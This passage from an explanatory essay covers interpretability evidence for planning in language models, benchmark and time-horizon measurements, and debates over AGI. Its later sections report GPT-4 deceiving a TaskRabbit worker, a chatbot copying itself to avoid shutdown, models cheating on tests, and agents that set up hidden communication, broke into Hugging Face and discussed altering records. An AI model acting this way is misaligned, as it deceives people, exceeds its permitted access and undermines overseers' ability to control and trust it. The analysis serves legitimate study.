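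At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activity included a representation of "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote lines ending in words like "habit" much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, so the hunger became "a powerful habit". When the researchers inserted a representation of "green", the model ended the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme.

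This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a plan. But the evidence is a few examples from a model whose weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models.

Ma and Rui (2026) asked in *Where's the Plan?* where open models get the rhyme from. A model could look back at the last word of the first line whenever it needs the rhyme, or copy the rhyme information to the line break and read it there. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the activity at the line break in one run with the activity at the line break in the other.

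In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, this made the second line rhyme with the other word 63% of the time at the best layer. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%, because there were only five pairs of lines. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. In all the other models, including a 70-billion-weight Llama model from Meta, changing the line break had almost no effect, and changing the last word usually did much more. Yet probes could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, as they could in Gemma, so these models represented the rhyme there without relying on it.

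Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is much more common, reporting it in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only 1 billion weights. To redirect a rhyme, they took the average difference between a model's activity on lines ending in one sound and its activity on lines ending in another, then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of the first line. In most models, this worked well only at the line's last word. That is weak evidence of planning, because changing the model's representation of the word it must rhyme with will change the rhyme even if the model chooses the rhyme at the last moment.

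The researchers have better evidence about the words leading up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have helped to set up the rhyme. In a separate test with questions, redirecting the answer from a word like "eye" to one like "heart" made models write "a" more often and "an" less often.

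Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets written by Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. In the larger models, they could often redirect the rhyme, but the rest of the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. The models seemed to generate most of the line with little influence from the rhyme, then draw on the first line near the end. In a minority of cases, the largest model planned a short phrase, such as "in the night".

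Short plans like this could explain much of the disagreement. If a model writes "in the" because it is planning to write "night" next, those words make the rhyme easier to guess, even if the model didn't plan the whole line.

The Qwen models planned more clearly over two words. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time on such prompts, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the representation of the coming word made "an" less likely, and strengthening it often corrected models that had wrongly chosen "a".

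Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may plan so little partly because of teacher forcing, in which the training text supplies "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning may put models under more pressure to plan.

### Planning while writing code

Nainani and colleagues looked for plans in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as it wrote short Python functions for 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They counted the model as planning if its activity represented a later token, and if suppressing that representation changed the next token, changed at least one token between the two, and removed the later token from the answer.

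In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. It did this by adding `key=lambda x: x[1]` to the sorting command, where `1` means the second item because Python counts from 0. When the model was about to write the comma before `key`, its activity already represented the `1`. Suppressing that representation made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the function failed its test.

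The model planned in 13 of the 60 tasks. It improvised in 11, meaning that the representation of a later token had an effect only immediately before the model wrote that token. The other 36 tasks got neither label. Some individual cases were ambiguous because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppressing the representation produced nonsense. The model also improvised its answer to the carrot couplet, ending with "a crunchy habit".

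The researchers then tested the version of the model without instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six were planned tasks would have been only about 1%. But the planned tasks may simply have been harder.

In several tasks this version also planned, but badly. In one, the model had to calculate the numbers given by n(n+1)(n+2)/6. It represented both the `2` from this formula and a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the minus sign, it wrote the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves plans the model could already make, rather than creating the ability to plan.

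Suppressing a representation can have side effects, because a representation that promotes the digit 1 may also have unrelated functions. Nainani and colleagues found some representations that promoted one relevant token and several unrelated ones. The individual examples are convincing because the changes make sense as code, but 13 out of 60 is only a rough estimate of how often such a model plans.

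### From plans to lasting goals

The table compares what these experiments found in five networks.

| Network and task | Represents later output? | Plans? | Searches over plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, chess puzzles | Yes | Yes | Partial evidence: it considers several sequences of moves |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes | Yes, in a few examples | Not shown |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
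| Qwen-3 14B, couplets | Yes | Occasionally, for short phrases | Not shown |
| Gemma-2-2B, short functions | Yes, in some tasks | Yes, in 13 of 60 tasks | Not shown |

A network can represent two options at once without searching. Haiku's activity included both "rabbit" and "habit", and Gemma-2-2B represented parts of two formulas, but neither experiment found a step where the network scored the options and picked the better one. The more strongly represented option may have determined the output, much as the most likely token usually becomes the output.

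None of these experiments found a lasting goal. The model uses its representation of "rabbit" only to finish one line. To find a lasting goal in a coding model, researchers could look for activity that tracks how close the software is to working, throughout a run and across different tickets. If reversing that activity made the model choose patches that broke the software, whatever the ticket, that would be good evidence of an internal objective. This would be difficult, because even in the grid study, where the goal lasted for only one task, the researchers had to alter every layer to redirect the model.

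Leela would be an easier place to start because its network also estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Researchers therefore already know where to find a measure that the network might use to compare moves. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these estimates that way.

None of these studies examined a model trained only on tickets. The experiments on Gemma-2-2B come closest. They suggest a ticket-to-code model could inherit the ability to make short plans from pretraining, since Gemma could plan before instruction tuning. Researchers could find out what training on tickets adds by running the same tests on a model before and after fine-tuning, and again after reinforcement learning. If Hanna and Ameisen are right about teacher forcing, reinforcement learning should increase planning more than fine-tuning does.

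## What coding systems do in use

Companies now train coding models on much more than tickets and finished patches. Breunig's *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* quotes an OpenAI job advertisement about training "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and work with other agents. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working after the harness compresses the older parts of a long run, and trained GPT-5.6 to divide work among several agents. Anthropic has described a research system that saves its plans to memory and hands tasks to other models. Given the login ticket, a system like this might list several suspected causes, start a copy of itself on each, read their reports and run the tests before anyone sees a patch.

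The harness can greatly affect what such a system achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two settings improved GPT-5.6's performance on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other turned on compaction, which shortens old text to make room for new. In one game, no model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. A low score may therefore reflect a poor memory system rather than a limit of the weights.

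### How general their abilities are

ARC-AGI-3 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar settings. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, called Provider Adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions per level as people.

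Critics object that the higher score depends on software that rival developers can't use. That matters for ranking companies, but a harness that manages memory doesn't solve puzzles by itself, and 62.7% is a high score for games that are supposed to be new to the model. The games are a more serious limitation. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, points out that they are closed and deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect. Real software projects are less predictable, partly because colleagues change their minds.

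METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and their times show how hard it is. METR then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures and finds the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If we plot success against the logarithm of task length, a curve of this type has the form

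p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. Suppose h is 8 hours and k is 1. The system then completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the task, not how long the system runs. It is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

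METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program that can score them. The people who set the baseline times know no more about the project than a new contractor would. METR found that systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

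In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

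Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and neither has an answer that a program can check.

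Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Part of the gap may arise because employees delegate harder tasks as models improve.

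METR also studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. But the estimate covers well-defined tasks, and Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers can't check much of this themselves.

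### Whether general intelligence has arrived

Several months before Astra's release, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, with humans as the clearest example. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, where three of the four authors work, describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

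Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that engineers built these models to produce language that looks thoughtful, so using that language as evidence of thought is circular. Salvaggio sees intelligence as closer to an inner state that lets someone raise and resolve doubts in response to a changing world.

The circularity objection works well against conversation as a test. It is weaker against software, as Salvaggio partly concedes, because we can check whether code runs, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. It is also weaker against unfamiliar puzzle games, since a system can't complete a level just by sounding thoughtful. The objection still applies somewhat to benchmarks, because companies can train on similar problems.

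The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a different objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in producing good outputs. He accepts that such a table might be larger than the visible universe, and rightly says this doesn't affect the conceptual point. But the hill-climbing claim is about competence across many kinds of task, and a system can have that competence even if Maudlin is right.

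In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that Chen and colleagues confuse success at individual tasks with intelligence as a whole, and that their argument works only because they change what AGI has historically meant. The November results give this some support. The failures don't settle the matter, because a person who could finish a week of programming but never design a useful experiment would still count as intelligent. But they do show that "almost all cognitive tasks", Chen and colleagues' informal starting standard, overstates what current systems can do.

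Chen and colleagues accept that today's models don't form independent goals and that coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Will Conner, objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations. If Conner is right, evidence about what these systems want bears on whether they are generally intelligent, whereas on Chen and colleagues' view, a system could pass every test of intelligence and we could still know nothing about what it wants.

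### What this adds to the argument about hill-climbing

Gradient descent set the weights of all these models, so their abilities are direct evidence of what it can do, regardless of how closely it resembles natural selection. At a minimum, they show that hill-climbing can produce more than narrow skills.

The systems' strengths also fit what we would expect from hill-climbing. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and score every attempt. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, so hill-climbing has very little feedback to use.

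The hill-climbing search drew heavily on human text and on the work of engineers who chose the tasks, wrote the tests and designed the harness. A supporter of the hill-climbing claim can reasonably answer that learning from others doesn't disqualify a mind, since people need a culture to learn from too. But the two cases still aren't equal, because humans built their culture themselves and no language model has done anything comparable.

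Current systems therefore support a narrower conclusion than human evolution does. Gradient descent can produce competence at a wide range of tasks from a record of human thought and well-chosen practice. We don't yet know whether it could do so without that record. The results also provide little evidence about a model trained only on tickets, which has had neither the practice nor the tools.

### Why the instructions matter

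Stories about AI systems pursuing goals are misleading when they leave out what people told the system to do. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience that GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In his version, it then went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people, and got a worker to solve the puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight.

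Nautilus compared this with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf. When GPT-4 lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 left out these prompts and interventions.

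So the researchers supplied the plan to hire someone and some of the persistence, but GPT-4 came up with the excuse about eyesight. Nautilus attributes the excuse to prediction, since poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman called Mary Brown to need help. That is plausible, although a prediction can still deceive the person who reads it.

Nautilus makes a similar criticism of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, who told an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Transcripts of such an experiment show that researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent will see that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, answered that someone who goes to fetch you a coffee doesn't first make sure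 that nobody can stop them. Running the same scenario with an ordinary instruction would help settle this. If the copying disappears, it depended on how strongly the researchers worded the goal.

### Persistence and cheating

Developers who use these systems also report persistence. In *Astra for Coding*, Armin describes giving Astra a weekend to build a version of Python with new features. He let it keep its own notes, start other agents and decide how to work. It ran for 35 hours, used about four billion tokens and delivered, in his words, "absolutely nothing of value". The first tasks on its list had names like 1, 2 and 3, and the last had names like "8b2c2b3".

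Armin suspects that training rewards finishing long tasks and hardly punishes bad code, but this is a guess from one developer's experience. The run is also weaker evidence of a want than its length suggests, because a system that keeps inventing further work may just be continuing rather than getting back on course after each obstacle.

Cheating gives a better idea of what a system is steering towards. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defined cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The model sometimes looked for hidden tests or the expected answer, which can help it get a passing score but doesn't help whoever needs the software.

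The cheating also made it impossible to measure the model's ability properly.

| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it thinks the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. Breunig cites a test by Anthropic in which a short instruction not to cheat reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate on a set of impossible coding tasks from 52% to 18%. Most of the cheating therefore depended on the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to cheat. The model still cheated 18% of the time, so a clear instruction isn't always enough.

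### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up communication that OpenAI never intended and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

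The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one particular weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the answers the benchmark requires. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they put their effort into deceiving it.

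Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident their tasks had no legitimate solution. An early account from OpenAI, relayed by The Decoder, had said instead that the agents broke in to steal solutions. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. When they discussed altering records of their actions, they wrote about fooling the scorer, not people.

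This evidence about motive has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that caused its behaviour.

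### What could explain it

The CAPTCHA correction doesn't apply here, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. They kept getting round obstacles for several days, so at least as a group they had a behavioural want for a passing score.

It is less clear that the agents had a goal that would outlast their tasks. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, as they might if they were devoted to a cause, but they may have had other reasons. Other agents often recruited those with little of their budget left, and told one of them that it had no score to lose. One researcher also said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent might sacrifice its own result without caring about the group if it treats a message from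 another agent as an instruction.

The agents are better described as pursuing the score at the expense of the rest of the instructions than as taking their task too literally. A literal reader would have noticed the restriction to one weakness and reported that the task was impossible. The agents also noticed the restriction, but treated it as something the scorer might catch them breaking.

Breunig thinks training explains most of this. OpenAI wrote that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while the new one often kept trying. Companies had trained models to persist, take notes and coordinate, and the agents did all of these things. Training is probably a large part of the explanation, which agrees with the controlled experiments in which learning to cheat on coding tests changed a model's other behaviour. But the investigators agreed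 not to examine how training had produced the agents' conduct, and OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training.

Breunig also advises people not to start by asking what the model wanted. Asking first about training and instructions is good advice, but the answers are compatible with the model wanting something. Breeding explains why a border collie herds sheep, and the collie may still want to herd them. If training rewarded passing scores until a model would work around almost anything to get one, the model has a behavioural want and the training explains it.

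The same weights couldn't have organised an attack on this scale without OpenAI's set-up. The company ran tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them enough budget to work for days, and connected them to a shared store of software that they could use to leave each other messages. These conditions don't explain why the agents kept going, though, since a model that stopped when it found its task impossible would have had no use for the messages.

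The most likely explanation seems to be that the system was trained to persist in pursuing a score and had unusual opportunities to do so. A single well-documented incident is enough to prove that a system can behave this way despite its instructions. But we can't infer from it how much each cause contributed, or how often this happens, because agents that give up quietly aren't reported.

Researchers could find out by rerunning the test in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time. They could assign solvable and impossible tasks at random, cut off communication between some of the agents, or tell others that nobody would record their result. If the agents told this stopped cheating, they would have been after the score. Running the version of the model from before reinforcement learning would show how much of the persistence came from that training. Wijk and colleagues couldn't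 try any of this on the main model because OpenAI didn't give them access to it and said its own researchers had no access either.
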